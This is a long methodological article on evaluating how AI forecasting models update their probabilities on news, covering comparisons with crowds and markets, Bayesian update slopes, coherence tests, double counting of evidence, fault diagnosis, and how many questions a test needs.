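Because P is the probability of the correct outcome, the counted change also depends on what happened. If the event doesn't happen, a crowd that raised its forecast from 55% to 70% has lowered its probability of the correct outcome from 45% to 30%.

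| Crowd's forecast of the event | Counted change if it happens | Counted change if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 70% | +8.5 points | −13.8 points |
| 80% to 95% | +5.3 points | −17.6 points |

The same model can therefore appear to update too much on one question and too little on another. The minus signs may cause a worse problem, because the paper defines the model's forecast as the probability of "yes". If the code follows both definitions literally, a model that agrees with the crowd will count as moving in the opposite direction on every question that resolved "no". This would help explain why agreement was so often below a third, but confirming it would require checking the code.

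The two changes also reflect different amounts of news. Suppose a question opens in January with the crowd at 40%, several events raise this to 65% by June, and a June article then reports nothing new. The crowd's change is 25 points. If the model sees only the June headline and goes from 40% to 45%, its change seems 20 points too small, though 5 points may be plenty for that headline. Giving the model all the headlines so far should reduce the problem, but the crowd also read full articles and the site's discussion.

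The measured interval may miss the crowd's reaction to the article entirely, because it ends on the day of publication and excludes forecasters who respond, say, two days later. All the intervals for a question also start on the same day and overlap, so the 1,613 pairs provide far less evidence than 1,613 independent pairs would.

The small models' poor results are still believable, but they are weak evidence about systems from late 2026, which are far larger and do their own research.

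### Newer models against market prices

Tao, Li and Fan (2026) made the closest comparison on current models. Their paper, *ForecastGym*, used prices from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi instead of the Metaculus crowd. Every two days, starting on September 14, 2026, they saved what four search services returned for 150 questions from those markets. After the questions resolved, they replayed the saved results to the models in order, with the market prices removed. The results could not reveal the outcomes because the searches took place before the outcomes were known, and the four main models were all released before the questions opened.

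Tao and colleagues compared update sizes for one of these models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, under several kinds of memory.

| What the model sees besides the question | Average update | Same direction as the market | Size relative to the market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| New results, its last forecast with reasons, and notes | 4.5 points | 59% | 0.76 |
| New results and its last forecast with reasons | 4.9 points | 59% | 0.83 |
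| New results only | 8.4 points | 50% | 1.24 |
| All results so far, no memory | 5.9 points | 49% | 0.91 |

With notes, the model's updates were about a quarter smaller than the market's, which Tao and colleagues call a mild underreaction. Without memory, they were about a quarter larger but matched the market's direction only half the time, so the larger updates look mostly like noise. Even with notes, matching the market's direction 59% of the time is a modest result. The size of the models' updates was only weakly correlated with the size of the market's (0.26).

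The market often had better information than the model, so the model's smaller updates don't show that it gave too little weight to what it read. On one question about first-week album sales, the search results contained projections of at most 46,000 units, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000, but a model that had seen only the projections was right not to move to 99%.

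Tao and colleagues examined why models had done much worse than the market on 111 forecasts. An AI judge attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missed public information as to misreading. The judge knew the outcomes, which may have made some missed facts look more decisive than they were. It also found clear misreadings. In one case, the question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. Every model had read that the limit was 226, but three still gave probabilities of 43 to 60%, compared with the market's 6%.

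The models were sometimes ahead of the market. When review scores appeared for a new release, the models quickly raised their probability that its average score would be above 90, while the market stayed below 50%. The average did end up above 90, but a comparison with the market would count these correct updates as overreactions.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of 12 models, compared the agents' accuracy over time with the market's, instead of comparing individual updates. It covers 230 Polymarket events from March to June 2026. The agents could search dated news but did not see market prices. Between the first and last third of an event's life, their average Brier score (on the 0 to 2 scale) improved from 0.670 to 0.606, while the market's improved from 0.597 to 0.438, so the agents improved only 40% as much as the market.

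The agents did respond to news. Their scores improved by 0.007 on average when little new evidence had appeared since the last date, and by 0.071 when a lot had. Without research tools, their scores hardly changed as events unfolded. Ye and colleagues warn that the market price may reflect information missing from their news archive. Their choice of dates probably also favours the market, because they preferred days when the price had just moved a lot in response to something the archive may not contain.

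*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) found a similar pattern with ten frontier models on 150 Kalshi questions. The models were most competitive with the market early in a question's life and much less so near the end. Underreaction by the models could explain this, but so could traders' better access to late information.

In FutureSim, the three-month news replay, Goel and colleagues also compared some forecasts with Polymarket prices at matching times. For the question of who would become Nepal's prime minister, they read the articles GPT 5.5 had cited and judged its updates appropriate. This check is more informative than the gap between the forecast and the market price because it takes into account what the agent knew, but it covers only one question.

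A model's forecasts can be less extreme than the market's without changing less over time. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found that models seldom went as close to 100% as the market did on events that later happened, even when the prompt included market data. But a model that forecasts 80% when the market is at 97% may still have moved as far as the market since the previous week.

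### Choosing the reference

Yuan and colleagues prefer the crowd's forecast to the final outcome as a benchmark because an outcome doesn't show what was reasonable to believe earlier. If the news supports a 60% chance, 60% is the right forecast, and someone who says 100% is overconfident even if the event happens. They also argue that averaging many people's forecasts removes individual quirks, that disagreement within the crowd reflects real uncertainty, and that Metaculus has a good calibration record.

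This is a strong argument against judging one forecast by one outcome, but it is weaker when there are many questions, because unjustified certainty then leads to a worse average score. Over many events with a 60% chance, always saying 100% gives an average Brier score of 0.40 (on the 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better), while saying 60% gives 0.24.

The main disadvantage of scoring forecasts against outcomes is chance. If the evidence supports 60% and an AI stays at 50%, its expected score is worse by only 0.01, and a tester would need almost 400 such questions for that difference to reach two standard errors. Comparing the AI with a good human reference could reveal the same error with far fewer questions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) makes a similar case for training, and uses Polymarket prices as the target because outcomes are noisy. But training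 on prices can't teach a model to find information that its inputs lack. The trained models stopped improving at a level that Levy attributes to the news summaries they received, and wrong summaries consistently misled them.

The crowd's forecast is also an imperfect benchmark, because it usually moves less than the forecasts of the members who react to the news. Suppose ten forecasters are at 40%, and three of them read an important report and go to 70%. The average rises to 49% and the median stays at 40%. The other seven forecasters may update a week later or not at all.

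A crowd can move too little even if everyone in it reacts correctly to what they have read. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, and two independent reports each have a likelihood ratio of 2. If half the crowd reads one report and half reads the other, everyone goes to 67%, and so does the average. Someone who had read both should be at 80%. A model that moves less than such a crowd would be underreacting even more than the comparison suggests. News that only the crowd has seen biases the comparison the other way, but a tester can't assume that the two errors cancel.

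The Metaculus crowd's forecasts may also no longer be purely human. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) notes that many forecasters can now privately consult the same AI systems. All the questions in EvolveCast date from after the release of ChatGPT, so some of the forecasters it uses as a reference may have asked a language model for advice.

Market prices react faster than most crowds, and traders lose money if they neglect the news. We can check whether the AI or the market is ahead by seeing whether the price later moves towards the AI's forecast or away from it. Tao and colleagues simulated buying whichever side a model favoured and selling two days later, which lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar. Trading costs explain part of the loss, but prices also tended to move away from the models' forecasts, so the market was usually ahead on these questions. The market's forecasts just before the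 events were also more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.176 (0 to 1 scale) against 0.217 to 0.244 for the four main models.

A market is a poor reference if few people trade on the question or if some of them have private information. The range of questions is also narrow, because more than 90% of the candidates Tao and colleagues found on each platform were about sports. They set quotas to include other topics. Almost all of the models' shortfall came from questions other than standard bets on match winners, spreads and totals.

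A study's result can depend on which human forecasters the AI is compared with. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that the average forecast of several language models had about twice the Brier score of a prediction market. An earlier study found language models as accurate as a human crowd, but the people in that crowd were volunteers who each forecast once. The two results are compatible because traders who keep revising their forecasts are much harder to match.

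Superforecasters would be the most natural reference, since they are accurate and revise often. But most of their detailed revision records come from the 2011–2015 tournament, and current AI models' training data may include the outcomes. ForecastBench and FutureEval compare AI with skilled humans on newer questions, but they collect single forecasts rather than revisions.

### A fairer comparison

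The largest flaw in the existing comparisons is that the humans and the AI have different information. A better reference would be a panel of skilled forecasters who see exactly what the AI sees. Each person would read the earlier news, state a probability, read the new article and state another. A second group would get only the new date, to show how much of the change comes from the passing of time. The tester should record individual updates and the average, and ask people to forecast alone and without AI help. With perhaps 20 people in each group and 100 news items, this would be expensive.

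The panel and the AI will often start from different probabilities, so the tester should calculate the slope from changes in the logarithm of the odds rather than changes in percentage points. If the panel goes from 40% to 60%, its odds rise by a factor of 2.25. An AI that starts at 70% and gives the article the same weight should go to 84%, a change of 14 points instead of 20. Comparing two random halves of the panel shows how closely skilled people agree, which gives a realistic standard for the AI.

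Testers who can't afford a panel can still improve on EvolveCast by using a crowd or a market. They can record the crowd or market forecast just before an article appears and again a few days later, leave out periods with other major news, and use the probabilities without rescaling. They should also use the outcomes to check whether the updates made the forecasts more accurate, because there is no reason for an AI to imitate updates that didn't.

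Whoever selects or summarises the news shouldn't know the outcome. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) had a language model write briefings of increasing detail for 40 resolved questions, once with knowledge of the outcomes and once without. Seven other models then made forecasts from the briefings. Without a briefing, they gave the correct outcome an average probability of 52%. The fullest briefings raised this to 69% when the writer knew the outcome, but only to 57% when it didn't. A search found explicit hints in fewer than 2% of the briefings written with knowledge of the outcome, so checking for such hints would not have caught the problem.

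## Testing updates on evidence of known strength

When an AI and a human crowd react differently to the same news, either could be wrong, because nobody knows exactly how strong the news was. In a laboratory task, testers choose the strength of the evidence, so they can calculate the correct update. The best current models make almost no errors on such tasks, but smaller models make large errors. Real news is harder for every model because the model has to judge the strength of each report itself.

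### A worked update

Psychologists have used the basic task since the 1960s. An experimenter secretly picks one of two bags of coloured chips, draws chips from it, and asks a participant how likely they are to have come from bag A. Suppose 70% of the chips in bag A are red, and 30% of those in bag B. The experimenter rolls a die and picks bag A on a 1 or a 2, so the starting probability of bag A is one third. The first chip is red. Drawing a red chip is 2.33 times as likely from bag A as from bag B, so the odds of bag A rise from 1:2 to 2.33:2, a probability of 54%.

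Researchers measure the update in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so that the starting point doesn't matter. Here the log-odds should go from −0.69 to 0.15, a change of 0.85. The measure of updating is then:

slope = actual change in log-odds ÷ correct change in log-odds

Someone who answers 45% has changed the log-odds by 0.49, so the slope is 0.58, which is an underreaction. Someone who answers 65% has changed them by 1.31, so the slope is 1.55, which is an overreaction. With many updates, the tester plots the actual changes against the correct ones and fits a straight line.

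This slope measures only how much weight a forecaster gives new evidence, but a forecaster can also lose track of old evidence. Unlike a test of excess movement, an urn task can separate these two faults. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), a human experiment with urns and stories, people gave informative clues too much weight and also let their log-odds slip back towards zero (a probability of 50%).

### People overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence

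Edwards's finding that people update too little, which psychologists call conservatism, held up in most later experiments. But these experiments used fairly strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that a survey of 21 comparable papers included none that used evidence with a likelihood ratio below 1.5.

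They therefore tested 500 people on 16 strengths of evidence, with likelihood ratios from 1.02 to 20. Participants knew the mix of suits in two decks of cards, saw one card from a deck chosen at random, and stated the probability of each deck. The following formula fitted their answers well:

actual change in log-odds = 0.88 × (correct change in log-odds)^0.76

The table shows what this formula implies for someone who starts at 50%.

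| Likelihood ratio | Correct forecast | Typical forecast | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.3 |
| 1.22 | 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 60.9% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 80% | 75.6% | 0.8 |
| 19 | 95% | 88.1% | 0.7 |

People overreacted to evidence with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8, which corresponds to a correct forecast of 64%, and underreacted to stronger evidence. Augenblick and colleagues attribute this to people's vague sense of how strong evidence is, which leads them to treat all of it as closer to average strength than it is. In support, they found that people who did worse on a test of careful reasoning made larger errors in both directions, and practice reduced the errors.

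Market prices show a similar pattern. In data on more than 20,000 sports events and on stock index options, prices moved too much early on, when each day's news carried little information. Near the end they moved by about the right amount or too little.

This complicates the advice to revise in small steps, because whether an update is too large or too small depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose ten independent reports each have a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Together they should raise a forecast from 50% to about 72%, but someone who overreacts to each one as the formula predicts would reach about 81%. (The errors may not add up like this if the reports arrive together, because people who saw three cards at once gave too little weight to the number of cards.) If the same person then hears decisive news, the update will probably be too small. Advice to make smaller updates would improve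 this person's response to the weak reports but worsen the response to the decisive news.

For the same reason, an AI with an average slope of 1 may still make both errors, so a tester should calculate separate slopes for weak, moderate and strong evidence.

### Language models on the same tasks

The strongest models of late 2026 can calculate the correct update when they are told how strong the evidence is. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four models 2,976 artificial cases. Each prompt contained a starting probability, six reports that were each right 65% of the time, and an exact description of how the reports depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. GPT-6 Luna updated too little. Its slope was 0.28, so evidence that should raise a forecast from 50% to 80% would raise it to only about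 60%. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to reports that agreed. The two weaker models answered with reasoning switched off, which may explain part of the difference.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players press buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then name the biased one. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the losses from misjudging the results by 10.9 percentage points, but the losses from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat humans at interpreting the results, but none beat them at choosing which button to press. Forecasting agents that do their own searches may likewise be weaker at choosing what to look up than at interpreting what they find. The task scored choices, so it can't be used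 to calculate a slope.

Older open models update less accurately. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters by showing them up to 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is (heads + 1) ÷ (flips + 2). After 75 heads in 100 flips, this is 74.5%. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' forecasts often moved too close to 0 or 100%.

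The larger models may not have believed that the coin was so biased, though. Samanta and colleagues asked them to predict the next flip and used their probability of answering "heads" as the forecast. A model that correctly believes heads has a 75% chance will answer "heads" nearly every time if it tries to be right as often as possible. Asking for a percentage would avoid this ambiguity.

Long sequences and the order of the evidence can also cause errors. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers inferred Llama 3.1 70B's beliefs from its internal activity during repeated games. The slope was about 1 in the early rounds and below 1 later. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models were roughly Bayesian, but the order of the evidence affected their answers even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes'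 rule.

*Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly models improved on a version of the two-bag task in which players only had to choose the likelier container. GPT-3.5 did 12% worse than humans, GPT-4 about as well, and GPT-4o 1% better, while o1 was nearly perfect. GPT-3.5 often ignored the starting probability, whereas GPT-4 usually used the right rule but made algebra mistakes.

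Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found slopes of only 0.30 to 0.48 in ten small models without chat training. They used statements about everyday matters, such as what a person's reading preferences suggest about their favourite author. They calculated the "correct" update from the model's own probabilities for the exact words of each statement, which depend on much besides its meaning. They suspect that the low slopes are related to how unlikely the statements were as text, so this is weak evidence of underreaction.

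Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models often started with a wrong idea of the coin's bias but then updated broadly as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the models' errors came from the starting point rather than from revision. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had earlier examined whether models learning from examples in a prompt satisfy the martingale property, with less favourable results. Murphy cites their work as a reason to doubt that a model's successive forecasts amount to proper Bayesian inference.

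Models can also learn the calculation by imitating a program that applies Bayes' rule, an approach called Bayesian teaching. But the best models already do this calculation well when the prompt states the strength of the evidence, so a test of real forecasting has to make the model judge that strength itself.

### Asking for a conditional forecast before the news

A tester can ask a model in advance how it would react to a possible event, and then compare this with what it does when the event happens. In the earlier example, a minister has a 20% chance of resigning this month, and a committee will soon decide whether to open an inquiry. The test has three steps:

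1. Before the decision, ask in separate sessions for the probability that the minister resigns, the probability of an inquiry, and the probability that the minister resigns with and without an inquiry.
2. After the decision, tell the model only what the committee decided, and ask again for the probability that the minister resigns.
3. In another session, give the model the full news report instead.

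Suppose the model initially forecasts 20%, and 50% if the committee opens an inquiry. The committee opens one, and the model moves to only 35%. Its log-odds have risen by 0.77, about half the 1.39 that its conditional forecast implied, so the slope is 0.55.

This doesn't show which forecast was wrong, because 35% may be better than 50%. With outcomes from many questions, the tester can check whether the conditional or the revised forecasts had better Brier scores.

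The third step is necessary because real events come with details that the condition leaves out. If members of the minister's own party voted for the inquiry, a forecast of 60% may be reasonable. The difference between the forecasts in the second and third steps shows how much these details changed the model's forecast. Time also passes between the conditional forecast and the decision, so the tester should ask the first questions shortly before it.

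Noise in the starting forecast affects both changes, so it pulls the slope towards 1, while noise in the conditional forecast pulls it towards 0. Averaging several runs of each question reduces both distortions.

The test needs no human crowd, and a tester can calculate the slope as soon as the committee decides, without waiting to see whether the minister resigns. No published study appears to have run it on AI forecasters, but several have checked whether models' forecasts are consistent with one another before any news arrives.

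### Coherence tests

The four forecasts from the first step should satisfy this equation:

P(resigns) = P(inquiry) × P(resigns if inquiry) + P(no inquiry) × P(resigns if no inquiry)

With the earlier figures for the minister (32%, 50% and 5.9%), the right-hand side is 20%. A model that gives these three figures but also gives a 30% chance of resignation is inconsistent. Its forecast would have to fall by an average of 10 points when the committee decides, so its updates would be predictable.

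*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models that are now old on this check and nine others. An answer counted as a failure if the contradiction was at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check above on 47% of the cases built from forecasting websites and 45% of those built from news articles. It failed a simpler check, that P(inquiry) × P(resigns if inquiry) equals the probability of both events, on 41% and 66% of cases respectively.

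Models that did better on the simpler check also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 between inconsistency and Brier scores on the two sets. For the check closest to updating, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11, although the first was 0.77 with another measure of inconsistency. One reason for the weak correlations may be that a program can pass this check by answering 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to make them consistent, but this did not reliably improve its accuracy.

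*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 newer models more thoroughly. Each model forecast the probability of 14 overlapping outcomes for a stock's return on the next day, with a separate session for each outcome. If the forecasts contradict each other, someone can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The paper calculated the largest profit that could be guaranteed this way. In one case, the forecasts were 40.0% for one range of returns, 38.3% for the next range and 81.7% for the two combined. Betting on each range separately and against the combination would guarantee a profit of 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

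The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

Further tests on GPT-OSS-120B showed that its coherence depended heavily on the prompt. Asking about all 14 outcomes at once removed almost all the contradictions, so testers looking for contradictions should ask about each outcome separately. Adding a relevant news headline increased the number of contradictions, as did adding irrelevant notes. One of the largest increases came from a note in which the user admits to knowing little about forecasting but has a gut feeling of 70%. Random variation can't explain much of this incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were the same in all five runs.

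Stated probabilities can still be useful for testing despite these contradictions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many different answers about the same case. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance. It was a much poorer guide to the beliefs of weak models.

A model can also be perfectly coherent at one moment and still fail to update well on new evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) comes closer to testing updates by checking whether two pieces of evidence together change a model's belief as much as their separate effects imply. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the typical discrepancy was a factor of about 5.7 in the odds, equivalent to the difference between 50% and 85%. Additional training reduced the discrepancy.

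### Asking the model to rate the evidence

If models can apply Bayes' rule, a developer might ask a model only for the strength of each piece of evidence and let a program calculate the forecast. Murphy tried this on saved search results for 80 questions. For each set of results, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical they would be if the event were going to happen, and in a separate call, how typical they would be if it were not. The program then calculated:

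likelihood ratio = (first rating + 0.5) ÷ (second rating + 0.5)

Ratings of 8 and 5 give a ratio of 1.55, which raises a forecast from 50% to 61%. Adding 0.5 to each rating prevents a rating of zero from producing a forecast of 0 or 100%. Zeros can be common when models estimate likelihoods. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite because the models had assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the two possibilities.

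Murphy's program also discounted the evidence by raising every likelihood ratio to the same power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.35, the ratio of 1.55 becomes 1.17, and the forecast rises from 50% to only 54%.

Murphy compared the results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where the Brier score ranges from 0 to 1. A higher index is better, and always answering 50% gives an index of 50.

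| Method | Brier Index | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast (market price or 50%) | 63.1 | 0.136 |
| Best version of the ratings, combined by Bayes' rule | 65.7 | 0.117 |
| The agent's own judgement | 70.4 | 0.088 |

The best version used short summaries of the search results and reminded the model of earlier evidence. Its score probably overstates its performance, because Murphy chose the discount of 0.35 using the same 80 questions on which it was scored. When the model rated the full text of each set of results without seeing the earlier ones, the best discount was 0.05, almost the same as ignoring the evidence. Asking the model directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio was even worse, and often produced large values with the wrong sign.

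The ratings may have failed because typicality is a poor substitute for likelihood. An article about a minister denying rumours may seem typical whether or not the minister later resigns, and a 10-point scale is too coarse to show small differences between low probabilities. A stronger model might give better ratings, but on this evidence, agents should make the overall judgement themselves.

### Counting the same evidence twice

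Multiplying likelihood ratios overstates the evidence when reports share a source. If three stories repeat the same leak and each has a ratio of 2, multiplying gives a combined ratio of 8 and raises a forecast from 20% to 67%. Counting the leak once, as it should be, raises the forecast only to 33%.

Murphy's discount is meant to correct for this double counting. At 0.35, the combined ratio of 8 becomes 2.07 and the forecast rises to 34%, which is almost exactly right for three copies of one story but far too low for three independent stories. A single discount can't be right for both cases. A low discount may also have helped because the ratings were noisy, so we can't infer from the best value, 0.35, how much double counting there was.

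The exact solution is to compare how likely the second report is, given the first, if the event will happen and if it won't. A newspaper that copies every leak would have printed the story either way, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Shao and colleagues tested how well models handle reports that are neither fully independent nor exact copies of each other. The weights in their results table for Claude Haiku 5.5 can be read as numbers of independent reports, so a weight of 3 means that three agreeing reports from one source count as much as three independent ones.

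| Correlation between reports from one source | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Haiku gave three copies of one report almost as much weight as three independent reports. Each report was right 65% of the time, so three copies should raise a forecast from 50% to 65%. The weight Haiku gave them would raise it to 86%.

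Telling the model to count each source only once improved Haiku's expected Brier score (0 to 1 scale) by 0.030 when the reports were copies, but worsened it by about the same amount when they were independent, because the model ignored useful evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had already weighted independent reports correctly, so following the instruction worsened their scores by 0.044. GPT-6 Luna improved by 0.014 on the same cases, although its answers seldom matched what the instruction required.

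The prompts in this experiment stated exactly how the reports were related. News articles rarely include this information, so a forecasting agent first has to find out whether reporters at two newspapers interviewed different people or copied the same story.

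## Reading the results and finding the fault

Measures of updating often give conflicting results. An AI can forecast badly without any excess movement, and news can justify large updates. The Brier score, averaged over the whole life of each question, shows which AI forecast better. The other measures mainly help explain why an AI did badly.

### One question, three forecasters

Suppose three AI systems forecast on five evenly spaced dates whether an event will happen before a deadline. It doesn't happen.

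| System | Forecasts | Update size | Mean Brier score (0 to 1) | Movement, including the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 55, 30, 50, 20% | 22.5 points | 0.169 | 0.255 |
| B | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40% | none | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| C | 40, 35, 30, 22, 12% | 7 points | 0.087 | 0.036 |

All three started at 40%, so the differences in score come entirely from revision. C scored best. A scored slightly worse than B, which never changed its forecast, because A was at 55% and 50% on two of the dates. But A's last forecast scored much better than B's (0.04 against 0.16), so scoring only the last forecast would rank A above B.

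Recording B's missing update size as zero would make B look like the most careful updater of the three. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of human forecasters, gave people who never updated an update size of 0.203, about 20 percentage points, taken from a regression of update size on the number of forecasts. With AI systems, a tester can instead leave questions with no updates out of the average and report how many there were.

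The movement figures are the easiest to misread. A reached its total by going back and forth. Up to its last forecast, its movement was 0.215, while its uncertainty fell by only 0.08. Its total is the closest to 0.24, the average movement expected of a rational forecaster who starts at 40%, but a quiet question normally has much less movement than that average.

None of this shows that C is the best forecaster. If the event had happened, the scores would have been 0.389 for A, 0.360 for B and 0.531 for C. Over many questions with these same forecasts, C would beat B only if fewer than 30% of the events happened. C may also not have read any news. If the event was equally likely on every day, a program given only the date would have lowered its forecast from 40% to 34, 26, 18 and 10%, and scored 0.077, beating C.

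### Matching signs to faults

With many questions, patterns like these become informative. The table lists six common faults, the signs of each, and a way to confirm it.

| Fault | Signs in the results | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor first forecast | Scores are already bad on the first date, and later updates are large but mostly helpful | Start every system from the same forecast |
| Report noise | Updates often reverse, and runs on one date differ about as much as forecasts on different dates | Repeat each date from the same saved notes |
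| Ignored news | Forecasts are about the same with and without the news | Put the most important article in the prompt |
| Overreaction to headlines | Later forecasts partly undo earlier jumps, even after averaging several runs | Measure the slope on weak evidence of known strength |
| No allowance for passing time | Forecasts on deadline questions stay flat in quiet weeks and end too high | Change only the date |
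| Early lock-in | Updates stop after the first few dates, or confidence grows without news | Compare with a fresh forecast made without memory |

The tester should check for noise first, because it can look like several of the other faults. A's forecasts could result from noise or overreaction. If five runs on the same date range from 30% to 55%, noise is enough to explain the forecasts. If the runs agree to within a few points, the tester should read the articles that came before each jump.

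A jump in the forecast after an article can still have more than one cause. Besides the weight that models give to rumours, *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* identifies recency bias (giving too much weight to the latest reports) and "definition drift", in which the model's understanding of the question's terms changes. Telling a model to react less to news wouldn't fix definition drift. A tester can look for it by asking the model on each date what would make the question resolve "yes".

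B's flat forecasts are consistent with three of the faults. If a fresh forecast on the last date gives 15% but the model stays at 40% when it can see its earlier answer, the fault is lock-in. If the fresh forecast is also 40%, the tester can add the most important article to the prompt. If the forecast then changes, the search had missed the article, and if it doesn't, that suggests the model gives the article too little weight. The date-only control then shows whether the model also fails to account for the passing of time.

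A tester can distinguish a poor first forecast from poor revision by plotting the gap between two systems' scores on each date. If one system is behind by 0.05 on the first date and still behind by 0.05 on the last, its main fault is probably the first forecast rather than the updating.

Real agents can have one of these faults without the others. In FutureSim, the three-month news replay by Goel and colleagues, GLM 5.1 made the fewest updates and performed poorly, but it was rarely overconfident. It gave a probability of 50% or more to only 3.7% of its wrong top answers. GPT 5.5, the most accurate agent, gave 50% or more to 27.4% of its wrong top answers and at least 75% to 9.1% of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro revised its forecast on almost every question, which helped it recover from a weak start.

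### Does an update measure predict accuracy?

The signs in the table are only useful for ranking AI systems if they predict accuracy on other questions. The split-half test that Atanasov and colleagues used on the Good Judgment volunteers can be adapted to AI in four steps:

1. Collect forecast series from many separately built systems on the same questions.
2. Split the questions at random into two halves, keeping related ones together, such as two questions about the same election.
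3. Measure updating on one half and Brier scores on the other. Then swap the halves, and repeat with many random splits.
4. Check whether the update measure still predicts accuracy among systems with equally good first forecasts and equally noisy answers.

The last step matters because noise makes updates larger and scores worse, so update size could predict accuracy among AI systems even if none of them misjudged the news. General ability could also make update size correlate with accuracy. In Paleka and colleagues' study of model consistency, error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.38 and 0.55 with Brier scores on the two question sets. Almost any measure on which stronger models do better will seem to predict forecasting accuracy to some extent.

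No published study appears to have run this split-half test on AI systems. The closest study is by Jenkins and Cardei, who gave seven models increasingly detailed briefings on 40 questions. They measured updating by how much closer the forecast came to the correct answer with each level of detail. This measure had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with the models' final Brier scores (p = 0.77).

One reason is that a model with a good first forecast has little room to improve. A model that starts by giving the correct answer a 90% probability can gain at most 10 points, while one that starts at 50% can gain 50. Jenkins and Cardei tried several measures that allow for this, and the best had a rank correlation of 0.71 with final accuracy. But these results come from the briefings whose writer knew the outcomes. With the other briefings, the models' forecasts changed so little that none of the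 measures could rank the models.

Individual forecasts gave a clearer result than model averages. Progress toward the correct answer by the third of the four levels predicted a better score at the fourth, and the link became about three times stronger when Jenkins and Cardei controlled for the accuracy of the first forecast. This is good evidence that testers should always control for the starting point, but not that the measure reveals a general skill, because the updates and the scores come from the same questions, and a forecast already close to the truth tends to stay there. The measure also requires knowing the outcome, so it can't give an early warning.

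He et al. found that higher Martingale Scores went with worse Brier scores, but they too measured both on the same questions. The 18 combinations in their forecasting test came from only six models, so the combinations were not 18 independent systems. They could not demonstrate the link when models predicted which papers a machine learning conference would accept, and they suggest this is because acceptance decisions are too noisy.

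Seven systems are too few for a proper test, because a correlation among seven has to be above about 0.75 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.45, as it was for update size among people, a study would need about 37 systems for an 80% chance of detecting it. Running one model with 37 different prompts would not be a substitute. Until there is such a study, it is reasonable to use update measures to look for faults in one system, but not to rank systems.

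### How many questions are enough

Differences between questions can easily hide differences between systems. Murphy analysed the scores of 12 versions of a forecasting agent on 400 questions, with five runs each. The question accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and the version for only 2.7%. The rest came from noise and from versions doing better on some questions than others. Even in the main test by Jenkins and Cardei, which used models from two companies, the question accounted for 85% and the model for 0.5%. The system's share would probably be larger if the systems were very different.

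The tester should therefore give systems the same questions and compare their scores question by question. On the Brier Index, where higher is better, Murphy's best agent scored 73.3 overall and Grok 4.20 scored 70.5, but Grok had entered only the first of two rounds. On the questions both answered, the gap was 1.4 instead of 2.8 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51).

Pairing also makes small differences easier to detect. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives the example of a forecaster whose probabilities are always one percentage point closer to the truth than a rival's. Separate confidence intervals for the two average scores would overlap almost completely, because both averages depend heavily on which questions the tester chose, but the paired differences would all favor the first forecaster.

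The number of questions needed depends on how much the paired differences vary:

questions needed ≈ (2.8 × standard deviation of the paired differences ÷ gap to detect)²

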